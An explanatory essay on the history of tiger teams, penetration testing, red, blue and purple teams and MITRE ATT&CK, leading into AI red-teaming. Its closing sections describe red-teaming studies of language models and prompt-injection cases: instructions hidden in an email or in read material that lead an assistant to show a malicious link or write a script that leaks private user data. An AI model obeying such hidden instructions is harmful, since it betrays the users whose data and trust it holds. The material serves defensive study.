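# Tiger teams, penetration testing and red, blue and purple teams: the computer-security practice behind AI red-teaming

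## Tiger teams: testing a computer system by breaking into it

AI red-teaming means trying to make an AI model or product behave harmfully or insecurely, so its developer can respond. The name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks an organisation as a real attacker would. Before red teams, computer security had the tiger teams of the early 1970s, which were small groups of experts with permission to break into a computer system to expose its flaws.

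### Shared machines and the malicious user

Most computers of the early 1960s ran one job at a time. An operator ran a program to the end and could then clear the memory and lock away the tapes before starting the next, which suited users with secret data. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) described the traditional principle of computer security as isolation, which meant keeping the whole machine somewhere hard to get into.

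Time-sharing ended this arrangement. A time-sharing computer switches among its users so fast that each of them, at a separate and perhaps distant terminal, seems to have it alone. Their programs and data share the same memory, and only the operating system, itself a program, keeps them apart. Universities needed this separation mostly to stop one person's bugs from wrecking another's work. The armed forces, though, wanted to put people with Secret clearance, Top Secret clearance and no clearance at all on the same machine.

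A large contractor proposed to sell commercial customers time on an IBM mainframe that it was also using for a classified aircraft project. The Department of Defense discovered that it had no policy on the matter (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). In October 1967 it set up a task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation. Ware's group considered wiretaps, stray radio emissions and maintenance staff who might rewire the hardware. In the software, it thought the most serious risk was probably incomplete design, meaning loopholes that the designers had not foreseen and that an attacker could look for. Operating systems were already too large for anyone to test every set of conditions that might arise. The group wanted, among other things, independent staff who would keep probing a system for weaknesses.

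Major Roger Schell of the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division later said of the Ware panel, "They offer almost nothing by way of solutions." In February 1972 he commissioned a second panel, and the consultant James Anderson wrote up its findings that October. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, based his argument on what he called the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who may write programs and uses them to seize control of the operating system from within. Guards and locked doors don't stop such a user, and neither did the commercial operating systems of the day, whose designers had planned for accidents and dismissed the idea that a customer would attack the machine on purpose. The Air Force could only clear every user to the highest security level or buy separate computers for separate levels, and the panel estimated that this cost up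 to $100 million a year.

### The name and the method

The term "tiger team" came from aerospace. Walter Williams, an engineer at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center, used it in *Program Management in Design and Development*, a 1964 paper of panel members' answers to questions about managing aerospace projects. He meant a group of "undomesticated and uninhibited technical specialists" whose job was to hunt down every possible source of failure in a spacecraft subsystem. By 1972 the phrase had reached computing, where Anderson put it in quotation marks. A 1974 Air Force report, which Karger and Schell reprinted with a commentary in *Thirty Years Later* in 2002, did the same. In computing, a tiger team looked for failures that an enemy could cause, rather than ones that might simply happen, and then caused them itself.

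Breaking in was rarely difficult, and Anderson noted that no known tiger team had yet failed. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for instance, tested one of its systems extensively in-house, then let teams from the intelligence agencies attack it between July 1971 and August 1972. Van Vleck recounts in *B2 Security Evaluation* that by the end the attackers were running the system from a distant terminal.

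A test that rests on the talent of whoever turns up is hard to repeat, and the System Development Corporation, a RAND offshoot whose Clark Weissman sat on the Anderson panel, tried to make a procedure of it. The company used the result, the flaw hypothesis method, on its clients' systems. It goes like this:

1. The testers study the system. They read the manuals and the program listings, and work out what the system has to protect and where control passes from ordinary programs to privileged ones.
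2. They write down suspected flaws. Each is a guess that the designers relied on something which may not hold. Known flaws in similar systems are a good source of guesses, and so are late changes to the design.
3. They rank the guesses by how likely each is to be right, how much an attacker would gain from it, and how much work it would take to check.
4. They test the guesses in that order, on paper against the program code where they can and on a live machine where they must.
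5. They generalise from the flaws they confirm. A programmer who made a mistake once has probably made it elsewhere, so every success sends the testers back to the second step with new guesses.

### The attack on Multics

The best record of a tiger team at work concerns Multics, a time-sharing system developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and sold by the computer maker Honeywell. Its designers had made security a primary goal from 1965, and it was probably the most secure operating system on the market. The Air Force wanted a Multics system for its Pentagon data centre, to serve Secret and Top Secret users together, and proposed a project to Honeywell to strengthen the system's security. Honeywell declined because it considered Multics secure enough. Schell and a young lieutenant, Paul Karger, then set out to collect evidence that Multics was not secure enough.

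They had less than half a person-month of work available each month, so they looked for only one vulnerability each in the hardware, the software and the surrounding procedures. Karger and Schell estimated that the break-ins took 257 person-hours, or six to seven working weeks, and $1,560 of computer time, excluding a hardware-testing program and the work of unscrambling passwords. They assumed the attacker was a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience programming Multics. They noted that a foreign intelligence service would readily commit several hundred times those resources.

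Within that budget they tried to behave as a real spy would, taking or altering data without the system's staff noticing. They therefore developed each attack on the Multics at the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State, before using it on the one at MIT, where a crash might have given them away. One attack ran at Rome throughout September 1972 without a crash. In October they had to retype it by hand at MIT because they lacked a good data link, and their typing errors crashed the MIT system twice in a day. An earlier failed attempt had also caused a crash, which the maintenance staff attributed to a disk error.

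To test the hardware, Karger and Schell wrote a program called the subverter, which ran in the background at MIT and once a minute attempted something the processor should refuse. It ran for 1,100 hours over the course of a year, trying each of 22 tests 2,000 to 4,000 times in case a failing component let one through. No component failed, but while experimenting with the subverter, Karger and Schell accidentally found a fault in the processor's design.

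Multics divides memory into segments, and the processor is supposed to check a user's permissions every time a program touches one. The processor's "execute" instruction told it to carry out another instruction stored elsewhere. The processor skipped a check when an execute instruction at certain positions in one segment pointed to an instruction at the very start of a second, and that instruction followed a pointer in the first segment to a third. The program could then read or write in the third segment without permission. With a slightly different layout, the check worked normally. Honeywell told Karger and Schell informally that a modification to MIT's processor had introduced the error, and that the company had then made the same modification at every other site. Karger and Schell reasonably blamed careless engineering and thought the design principle sound.

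The software flaws show more clearly how testers guess where to look. Multics kept the location of the current user's working memory in a register, a small store inside the processor. At first only privileged code could change this register, and the programmers who wrote the supervisor, the innermost part of the operating system, relied on that. The designers later let ordinary programs change it too and began searching the supervisor for code that still depended on the old rule, but they never finished. Karger and Schell guessed that the search must have missed something because the program was so large. They identified a case in about half an hour, confirmed it in eight hours, and spent another eighty building a convenient tool that used it.

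A second flaw was in how the supervisor checked addresses passed to it by users' programs. Karger and Schell made a pointer that changed each time it was followed, so the supervisor checked a harmless address and then wrote to a forbidden one. MIT banned pointers of that kind, which fixed this case but not the general problem. In 1973, researchers there audited the supervisor for gaps between checking and use, and found at least eight more that an attacker could exploit, according to Van Vleck.

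Flaws like these let the pair change the record Multics used to identify them, which gave them the access rights of any user, including the system administrator. They could also get the password file. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Van Vleck remembers a meeting at Honeywell where the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper. The demonstration was dramatic, but the attackers thought little of getting the password file, because anyone who can reach the best-protected file in a system can already reach all the others.

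Karger and Schell took the trap door far more seriously. A trap door is hidden code that lets an intruder back in after the owner has repaired the original flaw. To plant their first one, they assumed the identity of the staff who maintained the system's program library, altered the compiled copies of one routine, and set the files' dates back so that nobody would notice the change. The trap door did nothing unless a caller supplied a secret 72-bit key. Honeywell removed it after a briefing in the spring of 1973. They planted another at MIT, in the software for Honeywell's new model, the 6180, and this time allowed it to be distributed. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon, where Karger and Schell confirmed that it had arrived. It was harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Their report briefly hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication,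 during a security audit at General Motors, which also ran Multics.

Accounts differ on who attacked Multics and planted the trap door. Van Vleck, who was on the Multics side, describes a joint tiger team from the Air Force and the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor. The team called itself Project ZARF, after the plastic holder for a disposable coffee cup. Van Vleck's later history credits "Schell, Karger, and others". He also wrote that no back door ever turned up in a 6180. Karger and Schell contradict him, naming the routine they altered, and say that a Multics website was wrong to credit the trap door to MITRE. They are the better witnesses because they planted it. MITRE staff did work with the Air Force on the wider project, and one of them, Steven Lipner, gave *Fortune* magazine an interview about the findings, which may be how MITRE's name became attached to the break-in. Air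 Force officers seem to have led the attack and planted the trap door with some help from MITRE, though how much is unclear.

The pair used no privileged accounts on the machines they attacked, despite another rumour that they succeeded only because they had privileged access. Both had once worked on Multics at MIT, but they had left months before anyone thought of the evaluation. The legality of the work was never in doubt, because the Air Force bought time on the MIT and Honeywell machines under contracts which stated that the purpose was security testing. The pair also made it a rule to do no real harm. They kept their notes and the passwords they had unscrambled in a safe suitable for Top Secret papers, encrypted their attack programs when these were not running, and delayed publication until the flaws they described had been repaired. Karger and Schell add that they left no trap doors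 behind, which seems inconsistent with the one at General Motors unless they did not count it because it was disarmed. For several years MIT's staff phoned them after unexplained crashes in case they were responsible.

### From finding flaws to proving their absence

The exercise led Honeywell to take on the security work it had declined, which was what Karger and Schell needed. In 1985 the improved Multics earned a B2 rating, a fairly high grade, from the government's computer security centre. But Karger and Schell did not conclude that the Air Force should rely on tiger teams. They wrote in 1974 that such a team "can only show the existence of vulnerabilities but cannot prove their non-existence". Anderson had already explained that the outcome depends on who is on the team. If the team gets in and the owner repairs the flaws it found, others may remain. If the team fails, the owner learns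 only that these people could not get in, not whether the system is secure.

Multics was an example of this. The 6180 hardware happened to fix every flaw that the pair had reported in the older model, but a cursory look at the new machine turned up several more, any one of which gave access to all the information in the system. The pair went from first suspecting one of these flaws to having a working attack in under five person-hours. In September 1973 they demonstrated it by sending an illicit message to the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. Honeywell did not find the cause until the following March.

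A long run of failed attacks by good teams is probably some evidence that a system is free of ordinary bugs, but it is almost none that the system is free of a flaw someone has hidden on purpose. A tester who tried a million keys a second on that first trap door would need about 150 million years to try them all. Reading the source code might not help either, because Karger and Schell had altered only the compiled version. They also described how a doctored compiler could insert a trap door every time the owner rebuilt the system from clean source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a compiler and made it the subject of his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

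Their remedy was the one that Schell had brought to the Anderson panel. Every attempt by a program to reach data should pass through a single checking mechanism, the reference monitor, which must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for someone to prove it correct. The software part of this mechanism is the security kernel. Size was crucial, because nobody could hope to verify the 200,000 to 300,000 instructions in one Honeywell operating system of the time and its supporting software. A demonstration kernel that MITRE wrote for a minicomputer had about 1,000. With a kernel, as Schell saw it, the evaluator only has to check that the kernel correctly implements a mathematical model of what security requires, rather than imagine every possible attack.

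That proved harder than it sounded. The Air Force stopped its kernel work in August 1976. Prototypes suggested that the privileged core of Multics could be cut by about half, with a noticeable loss of speed. The smaller core never became part of the product. A group at the University of California at Los Angeles verified 35 to 40 per cent of a kernel for Unix before its project ended. A more basic difficulty was that a proof covers only what the model covers. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe how programs could leak secrets through side effects that the models had left out. For example, a Top Secret program could signal to an uncleared one by opening and closing a file that both could read. Karger and Schell still concluded from two later kernels, one for Digital Equipment's VAX computers and one for ordinary PC processors, that the approach was practical and that the large vendors were ignoring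 it.

By 2002 the usual way to check whether a system was secure was to have authorised hackers attack it. Karger and Schell called this "utterly useless" for finding malicious software that waits for a secret key, but added in a footnote that penetration testing still had its uses. One of them was working in IBM's ethical-hacking laboratory at the time. Such tests did find vulnerabilities that could then be repaired, but finding none did not prove that a system was secure.

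## Penetration tests, adversary emulation, and red, blue and purple teams

Authorised break-ins became a trade. Its main product is the penetration test, an attack within an agreed scope to find and report vulnerabilities. The tiger teams of the 1970s mostly attacked a few large government machines, whereas a penetration tester today is more likely to be a contractor who spends a week or two testing the network of a bank or a hospital.

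Rules created much of the demand for testing. The US Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required federal agencies to test their security at least once a year, and the payment-card companies require many of the businesses that handle card data to commission penetration tests. Testers also gained written methods to follow. The best-known official one is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Another was the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual. By 2008 testers could also download BackTrack, a free disc with more than 300 attack and analysis tools.

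Qualifications for penetration testers followed. The Certified Ethical Hacker examination mainly tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Candidates for the Offensive Security Certified Professional certificate get almost 24 hours to break into a set of practice machines, then write a report on how they did it. In Britain, CREST accredits both testing companies and individuals. A certificate shows that someone knows the standard attacks, but the result of a test still depends on who is on the team, as Anderson said of tiger teams.

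### One penetration test from start to finish

Suppose a hospital hires a firm to test the website where patients book appointments. Before testing starts, both sides sign the rules of engagement, a written agreement on what the testers may attack, how and when they may do it, and what legal protection they have. Without this agreement, the testers would be committing a crime in most countries.

The agreement lists the network addresses the testers may attack and the ones they must leave alone, such as those of the machines that run intensive care. It sets the hours of work and the permitted tools, and gives the phone numbers to call if something crashes. It also has to cover what happens if the testers come across a real intruder. Scarfone and colleagues advise them to stop work on the affected systems while the hospital responds. If another company hosts part of the site, that company usually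 has to consent in writing too. Testers who will also try to walk into the building carry a signed form to show to guards or the police.

In the first technical stage, reconnaissance, the testers collect information that any outsider could find. They look up who registered the hospital's internet addresses and gather staff names from its web pages. Sometimes they search the bins for passwords on scraps of paper.

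Next, the testers run a scanner, a program that contacts every permitted address to identify which machines respond and what software they run. It then compares the version numbers with public lists of known vulnerabilities. Scanners raise many false alarms and miss unusual flaws, so the testers also guess at possible flaws themselves, much as in the flaw hypothesis method.

A scanner reports possible vulnerabilities, and a penetration tester goes further by exploiting them to prove they are real. If the booking form passes whatever a patient types straight into a database query, a tester could type part of a query in place of a name and get back other people's records. If those records include an administrator's password, the testers log in with it and scan again from the inside. Most penetration tests look for combinations like this, where several modest flaws together give more access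 than any one of them would.

The testers stop if the next step would do damage. They record each command and when they ran it, so that the hospital can tell their work from a real attack and check whether they caused a fault they are blamed for. If they gain control of a critical system, they tell the hospital at once rather than waiting for the report.

The testers then rate each vulnerability they found, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives it a number from 0 to 10 based on such things as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet and how much harm it allows. The basic score describes the flaw in general, so the testers also have to judge how much it matters in the system where they found it. The same flaw is more serious in a database of patient records than in one that holds the canteen menu. Scarfone and colleagues also want testers to look for root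 causes. For example, forty missing software updates probably mean that nobody is in charge of updating.

The report lists each vulnerability, its rating and a suggested repair, often in separate versions for managers and technicians. The hospital's staff try each repair on a copy of the system before installing it on the real one. The testers then repeat the original attack exactly, since a different test would not show whether the repair had worked. Some organisations save money by having the responsible staff sign a statement that they made the repairs instead of retesting. Scarfone and colleagues consider this riskier.

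### Red teams, blue teams and Eligible Receiver

A test like this finds flaws in the website, but it may show little about whether anyone at the hospital would notice an intruder, because the staff know that the testers are coming. Scarfone and colleagues mention administrators who tighten their settings before an assessment and change them back afterwards.

A red team tests an organisation's defenders as well as its machines. It has a goal, such as reaching the payroll database, and if one vulnerability is enough to get there, it has no reason to list the others. Usually only a few senior people know about the exercise. The defenders, or blue team, find out when they detect something, and the main results are how long that took and what they did next. Scarfone and colleagues call this covert testing. It costs more than an open test, partly because the attackers have to work slowly to stay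 hidden, and it misses many vulnerabilities, but it shows how the organisation responds on an ordinary day. Red teaming and penetration testing overlap, since a penetration test can also assess the defenders, and people who sell these services use both names loosely.

The team colours come from war games. Prussian officers in the nineteenth century used blue blocks for their own troops and red for the enemy. American planners kept the convention during the Cold War, when red was also the colour associated with the Soviet Union.

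In June 1997, the US military held Eligible Receiver 97, an early large exercise of this kind on computer networks. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs it from declassified documents. A red team from the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, played North Korea, Iran and Cuba, using ordinary equipment and tools that anyone could get from the internet. A blue team from several agencies advised on the response.

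The attacks on the power grids and emergency phone lines of eight cities were simulated in a tabletop game, according to Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, but the red team really did break into the computers of US Pacific Command. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said afterwards that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30 per cent of what it could have. He was judging his own side's success, but the Defense Department acted as if it believed him. In December 1998 it set up its first joint command for defending networks, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command.

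The exercise also showed that officials could not easily tell a crime from an act of war, so they did not know whether the police or the armed forces should respond. A list of software flaws would not have revealed this problem. In slides included in the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, the Joint Staff proposed more red teams to check that the remedies worked, a retest on a much larger scale.

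### ATT&CK and adversary emulation

In adversary emulation, a red team copies the known behaviour of a particular real attacker. If its members simply used their favourite techniques, the exercise would test the defenders against people who may not resemble any likely attacker.

Most teams that do adversary emulation use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques kept by MITRE, the research contractor that had worked with the Air Force on Multics. In 2010 MITRE turned part of its own corporate network into a laboratory where one group imitated known intruders and another tried to spot them. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains that both groups needed a common way to describe what intruders do. MITRE drew up the first version in 2013 and published it in May 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

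A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, for example to obtain passwords. A technique is a way to reach that goal, such as copying passwords out of the operating system. Many techniques divide into narrower sub-techniques, such as reading the passwords from the memory of a certain Windows process. A procedure is the exact way a particular attacker carries out a technique or sub-technique. Strom and colleagues give the example of APT28, a Russian group, using the Windows scripting tool PowerShell to get inside that process and take the passwords. The entry for a technique lists groups that have used it and any advice MITRE has on detecting and preventing it.

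The current version, the twentieth, came out on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month, the part on company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and smaller parts cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. The whole catalogue includes 182 attacker groups and 61 campaigns. Attacks on US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems are among the new campaigns. MITRE sometimes changes the tactics too. In April, it split "Defense Evasion" in two, so that hiding from a defence and disabling it now count as separate goals.

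To turn a report on an attacker into an emulation plan, a team first matches each action in the report to a technique. According to *Introducing the all-new Adversary Emulation Plan Library*, a post from a MITRE research centre, the team then finds out which tools and commands the attacker used, and at what stage of the break-in, and writes its own version of each step. Each version doesn't have to be an exact copy, but it must leave the same traces in the defenders' records as the real attack would.

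MITRE's first plan of this kind copied APT3, a group that researchers have linked to Chinese intelligence. It had three phases: getting in and setting up, spreading through the network, and collecting and removing data. Public reports rarely describe an intrusion completely, so MITRE's *APT3 Adversary Emulation Plan* (2018) fills the gaps with best estimates from experience. An emulation is therefore partly a reconstruction, and defenders who pass this one have shown only that they can stop the team's version of APT3.

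A deeper limit is that ATT&CK draws largely on public reports of past incidents. Strom and colleagues point out that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. Undiscovered intrusions produce no reports. MITRE does add some techniques that researchers have demonstrated and no known attacker has used, but a catalogue of past behaviour offers little information about an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

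Even a known technique is hard to cover fully. An intruder can learn how a Windows machine connects to its network by running a small program called ipconfig. A defender who watches only for ipconfig will miss an intruder who gets the same details through PowerShell, and raising an alarm every time ipconfig runs will annoy the technicians who use it all day. For reasons like these, Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist and call full coverage unrealistic.

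The best argument for the catalogue is that attackers' goals change much more slowly than their methods. An intruder who gets in through a new flaw still has to find passwords, move between machines and carry the data out, and may well do so in familiar ways. A defender who knows them has a fair chance of catching the intruder at one of these later steps.

### A red team in critical infrastructure

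The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends its red team to organisations that ask for it. In November 2024 it published *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, an unusually full account of one such exercise at an unnamed organisation. The report covers about three months of work and labels the team's actions with their ATT&CK numbers.

The team's first attempt, tailored emails to 13 employees, failed. One employee ran two malicious files, but a security product that the team had not known about blocked them. The product also raised an alert, which nobody read.

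The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing machines and found a web shell, a small program that lets a remote user give commands to a server. It was probably left over from the organisation's vulnerability disclosure programme, which let outsiders look for flaws and report them. The security staff had warned management about the outdated software on that server, and management had accepted the risk. After an outsider broke in through the server, the staff installed a firewall to protect it but set the firewall to monitor traffic without blocking it.

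The team moved from the web server to a shared file store that held hundreds of users' personal folders, including unprotected keys and a readable password. Within a week it had spread to several Linux servers. After about two weeks it had taken over a domain controller, the machine that checks identities for the Windows network, and could move to nearly any Windows computer. It got into several of the sensitive systems that the organisation had set as targets. Late in the exercise it opened a control screen for industrial equipment, but it had little time left and never found a way to the equipment itself.

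The defenders had a mixed record. CISA thought the web shell too dangerous to keep secret and formally notified the organisation, whose staff then searched for intruders. On the Linux side, they noticed an administrator's key being used at odd times, followed the network traffic, and over several weeks cut the team's access back to four machines. Eventually the two sides agreed that the defenders would only watch and report, so that the exercise could continue. It is unclear how much the defenders would have found without the warning, so their success is weaker evidence than their failures. On the Windows side, they missed the theft of passwords and the forged credentials that followed. Some old machines had no monitoring software, and the team stayed on those for months.

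In a second phase the team stopped hiding and staged 13 events to provoke a reaction. It tried to send out a gigabyte of fake sensitive data, but one of the organisation's filters probably blocked it. The team then got the same data out in smaller pieces, and the organisation cut off the connection some hours later. The team also ran imitation ransomware in front of nine users. Two of them reported it, and one kept closing the program and carried on working.

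CISA advised the organisation to put better barriers between its public-facing machines and its internal network, to watch network traffic as well as individual computers, and to manage identities centrally. It criticised managers for underrating a danger their own staff had pointed out. It also asked software makers to ship products with safer settings, because customers were suffering the consequences of insecure settings. Some defences held up. For example, the team stole the scrambled passwords of 115 service accounts but could not unscramble any of them.

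### Purple teams

One of the 13 events went differently from the rest. The red team created new accounts, gave them the highest administrative rights on the Windows network, and got no response. When the team compared notes with its contacts in the organisation, it learned that an alert for this action existed but was switched off. The staff turned it on, the red team repeated the action, and the alert appeared on the defenders' screens.

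That was a small purple-team exercise. In a purple team, the red and blue sides work together, sharing each attack and checking whether the defenders detected it. Rapid7, a security company, describes the result as a learning loop rather than a one-time test.

The theft of the Windows passwords would have suited a purple-team exercise. Domain controllers regularly copy password data to one another. The red team used its stolen access to pose as a domain controller and request the data, and the defenders did not notice. In a purple-team exercise, the attackers would first tell the defenders which technique they were about to use, from which machine and when, and the defenders would say what they expected to see. After the attack, both sides would go through the records together to check whether the real domain controller logged the request, whether the log reached the central monitoring system,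 whether a rule there raised an alert, and whether the person on duty understood any alert that appeared.

Each "no" calls for a different repair. If the log was there but no rule used it, the defenders could write one that raises an alert whenever a machine other than a domain controller requests password data. The red team would then repeat the attack, first in the same way and then with another tool, in case the rule recognised only the first. The defenders would also check that normal copying between controllers did not trigger the rule, because people soon learn to ignore an alert that is usually wrong. All this might take an afternoon. Teams can do the same with a whole chain of techniques, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Maturing Threat Informed Adversary Emulation with ATT&CK* recommends as a way to find points where defenders could catch an attack earlier.

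A purple team exercise gives up surprise. Analysts who know when an attack is coming are likely to find it if their tools can show it, but that doesn't reveal whether a tired colleague on the night shift would notice it without warning. An organisation that wants to test both its tools and its analysts' alertness can run a secret exercise first. CISA does this in its SILENTSHIELD assessments of federal agencies, where the red team spends a long period imitating a foreign state's hackers without notice before it meets with the agency's staff.

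## What AI red-teaming borrowed

In February 2017, specialists in AI, drones, computer security and counterterrorism met at a workshop in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. A year later, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) urged AI developers to borrow good practices from computer security, starting with red-teaming. They described red-teaming much as a security professional would, except that they made the blue team optional. They also widened the job from the start by asking AI red teams to look for "safety issues" as well as security vulnerabilities.

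They thought red-teaming would particularly suit AI-assisted hacking and adversarial machine learning. Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs designed to fool a model, such as a slightly altered photograph that an image classifier mislabels. Researchers had published many theoretical papers on such inputs but had only just begun to test real systems with them.

Brundage and colleagues also left open whether a red team could find most of the serious vulnerabilities in an AI system, or whether there were too many ways to attack one. They did not know what skills it took to undermine such a system, or how far those overlapped with the skills needed to build one. If only people who could build a model could break it, developers would have few attackers to worry about. The group also considered formal verification, which Karger and Schell had preferred to tiger teams, but many at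 the workshop doubted that anyone could prove much about systems as complex as modern AI.

### Crowdworkers as attackers

Two of the 2018 authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, another AI developer, where they helped run a large experiment. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which collected 38,961 attacks on language models. A similar earlier collection had about 5,000 conversations.

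The attackers were 324 people in the United States, nearly all recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. Their instructions were to "make the AI behave badly" on topics they chose. At each turn the model produced two replies, and the participant picked the more harmful one. This gave the attacker two chances to find a bad reply and Anthropic a record of which replies people considered worse. At the end, participants rated their own success from 0 to 4, without knowing which model they had been talking to.

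The twelve models came in three sizes and four types. The largest had 52 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The first type had no special protection. The second was given examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation before it replied. The third generated 16 replies and kept the two that a separate scoring model, trained on participants' choices, rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewarded it for replies the scoring model rated highly.

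The main result was that models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the others. But only the scoring model's ratings showed this trend. The participants' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The reinforcement-learning models had been trained to earn high ratings from the scoring model, which may explain some of their apparent improvement. The models that picked from 16 replies were the hardest to attack at any size, apparently because they tended to give evasive answers.

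The experiment partly answered the question about skills. People with no known expertise rated about 35 per cent of their attacks as successful. Some were much better than others, and about 50 of them produced 80 per cent of the attacks. As with a tiger team, the outcome depended on who took part. Some participants raised their earnings by asking for one insulting word after another. None tried to get the models to write malicious code, although the models' training data included computer code. Participants needed little skill to get an answer about how to build a bomb, but the researchers could not always tell whether the answer was dangerous, because judging it could require a chemist's knowledge.

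It was also hard to tell whether an attack had succeeded, unlike in a computer break-in, where the intruder either has the password file or doesn't. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations again and compared their ratings with the attackers'. Agreement was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

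Ganguli and colleagues kept the link between attack and repair. They defined red-teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them, and they used the participants' choices to train safer models. A penetration tester's report also leads to repairs, but the technicians who make them know which line of code they are changing.

### The attacker's vocabulary

Microsoft's AI red team grew out of the company's existing red-teaming work and became a separate team in 2018. At first it looked mainly for ordinary security vulnerabilities and for ways to fool older kinds of machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 80 operations that the team carried out between 2021 and October 2024.

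The team describes each finding in terms that a security professional would recognise. It names the system, the actor whose behaviour the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques they use, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. Where it can, it adds the technique's number from ATT&CK or from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. Four of the examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues give look like this:

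| System | Actor | Technique | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that summarises email | Scammer | Hide instructions to the model in an email | The model often cannot tell its owner's instructions from other text | The assistant shows the user a malicious link |
| Video-processing application | Attacker | Upload a malicious video file | Outdated software component | The attacker gains extra access rights |
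| Chatbot | Person in distress | Talk about depression or self-harm over several turns | Poor safety training | The user's mental health may suffer |
| Image generator | Average user | Ask for "a secretary" or "a boss" without giving a gender | Bias in the model | The images reinforce stereotypes |

The attack on the video application had little to do with AI. The testers scanned the services behind the application and found an old version of FFmpeg, a free video-processing program used in many products. They wrote a malicious playlist file and submitted it. When FFmpeg processed such a file, an attacker could make the server send requests to machines that outsiders could not reach, and the replies revealed details of the internal network. Security professionals call this server-side request forgery and have known about it for years. The developers installed a newer version of FFmpeg and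 cut it off from the rest of the network. All three techniques in the team's write-up came from ATT&CK, and testers who only typed prompts into the model would probably have missed the flaw.

In another operation, the team combined old and new methods. To discover the names of internal functions, it prompted the model in a language the model had seen little of in training. It then hid instructions in material the model would read, which got the model to write a script calling those functions. The team ran the script and took private user data. Penetration testers also look for combinations like this.

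The vocabulary fits the last two rows of the table less well. For the chatbot, the team filed its role-playing under "Defense Evasion", ATT&CK's old name for hiding from or disabling a defence. But someone who tells a chatbot about thoughts of self-harm isn't trying to evade anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scheme does not assume hostile intent. They also think a harmful reply is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone has worked to get it. That is a good reason to test for such replies, but a tester who imitates an innocent user is doing product testing, although the term "red-teaming" comes from attack simulation.

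Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that testers can usually reproduce a security vulnerability, explain it and rate its severity. A harmful reply, by contrast, may appear on one attempt and not on the next, and nobody may know why. To test the image generator for bias, the team therefore sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

Repetition on this scale is tedious, so Microsoft wrote PyRIT, a free toolkit that rewrites prompts, runs known attacks and scores the replies. AI red teams use it roughly as penetration testers use a scanner. People still have to decide what counts as a failure, and Microsoft's team relies on specialists for subjects like medicine, where automatic scoring is less reliable.

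### One entry in two catalogues

MITRE began ATLAS in October 2020 and modelled it closely on ATT&CK. In the July version of *ATLAS* (2026), 14 of the 16 tactics refer to a matching tactic in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a similar model to practise on.

Each catalogue has an entry on supply chains. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise* describes the ATT&CK entry, in which attackers tamper with a product before it reaches the customer. They might alter its source code, its developers' tools or its update system, or sell a counterfeit. Karger and Schell's trap door, which Honeywell unknowingly shipped to the Pentagon, would fit this entry.

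The ATLAS version, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, covers only the parts of the supply chain specific to AI: the hardware, the training data and its labels, the AI software, and the model itself. The attacker's plan is the same in both entries, but defenders have to check different things. An attacker can poison a training set without changing any code, so comparing every program file with a clean copy would not reveal the attack. According to the AI entry, the attacker may also need a second way into the system to complete the attack.

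ATLAS differs more from ATT&CK in its evidence. ATT&CK mostly records what real attackers have done, and there were few known attacks on AI systems to record. ATLAS therefore labels its techniques by maturity. In the 2026 version, collecting a victim's publicly available models and data is "Realized", searching for research on a model's weaknesses is "Demonstrated", and learning about a company's AI from its technical blogs is only "Feasible". A team that builds an exercise from ATLAS should check these labels, because an exercise that uses only "Feasible" techniques does not imitate any known attacker.

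The catalogue is growing quickly. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) reported in May that one of its projects had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, focusing on language models and AI agents that act with little human oversight. ATLAS sometimes lags behind ATT&CK, the framework it is modelled on. MITRE split the "Defense Evasion" tactic in ATT&CK in April 2026 but had not yet split it in ATLAS in July.

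### The public contest

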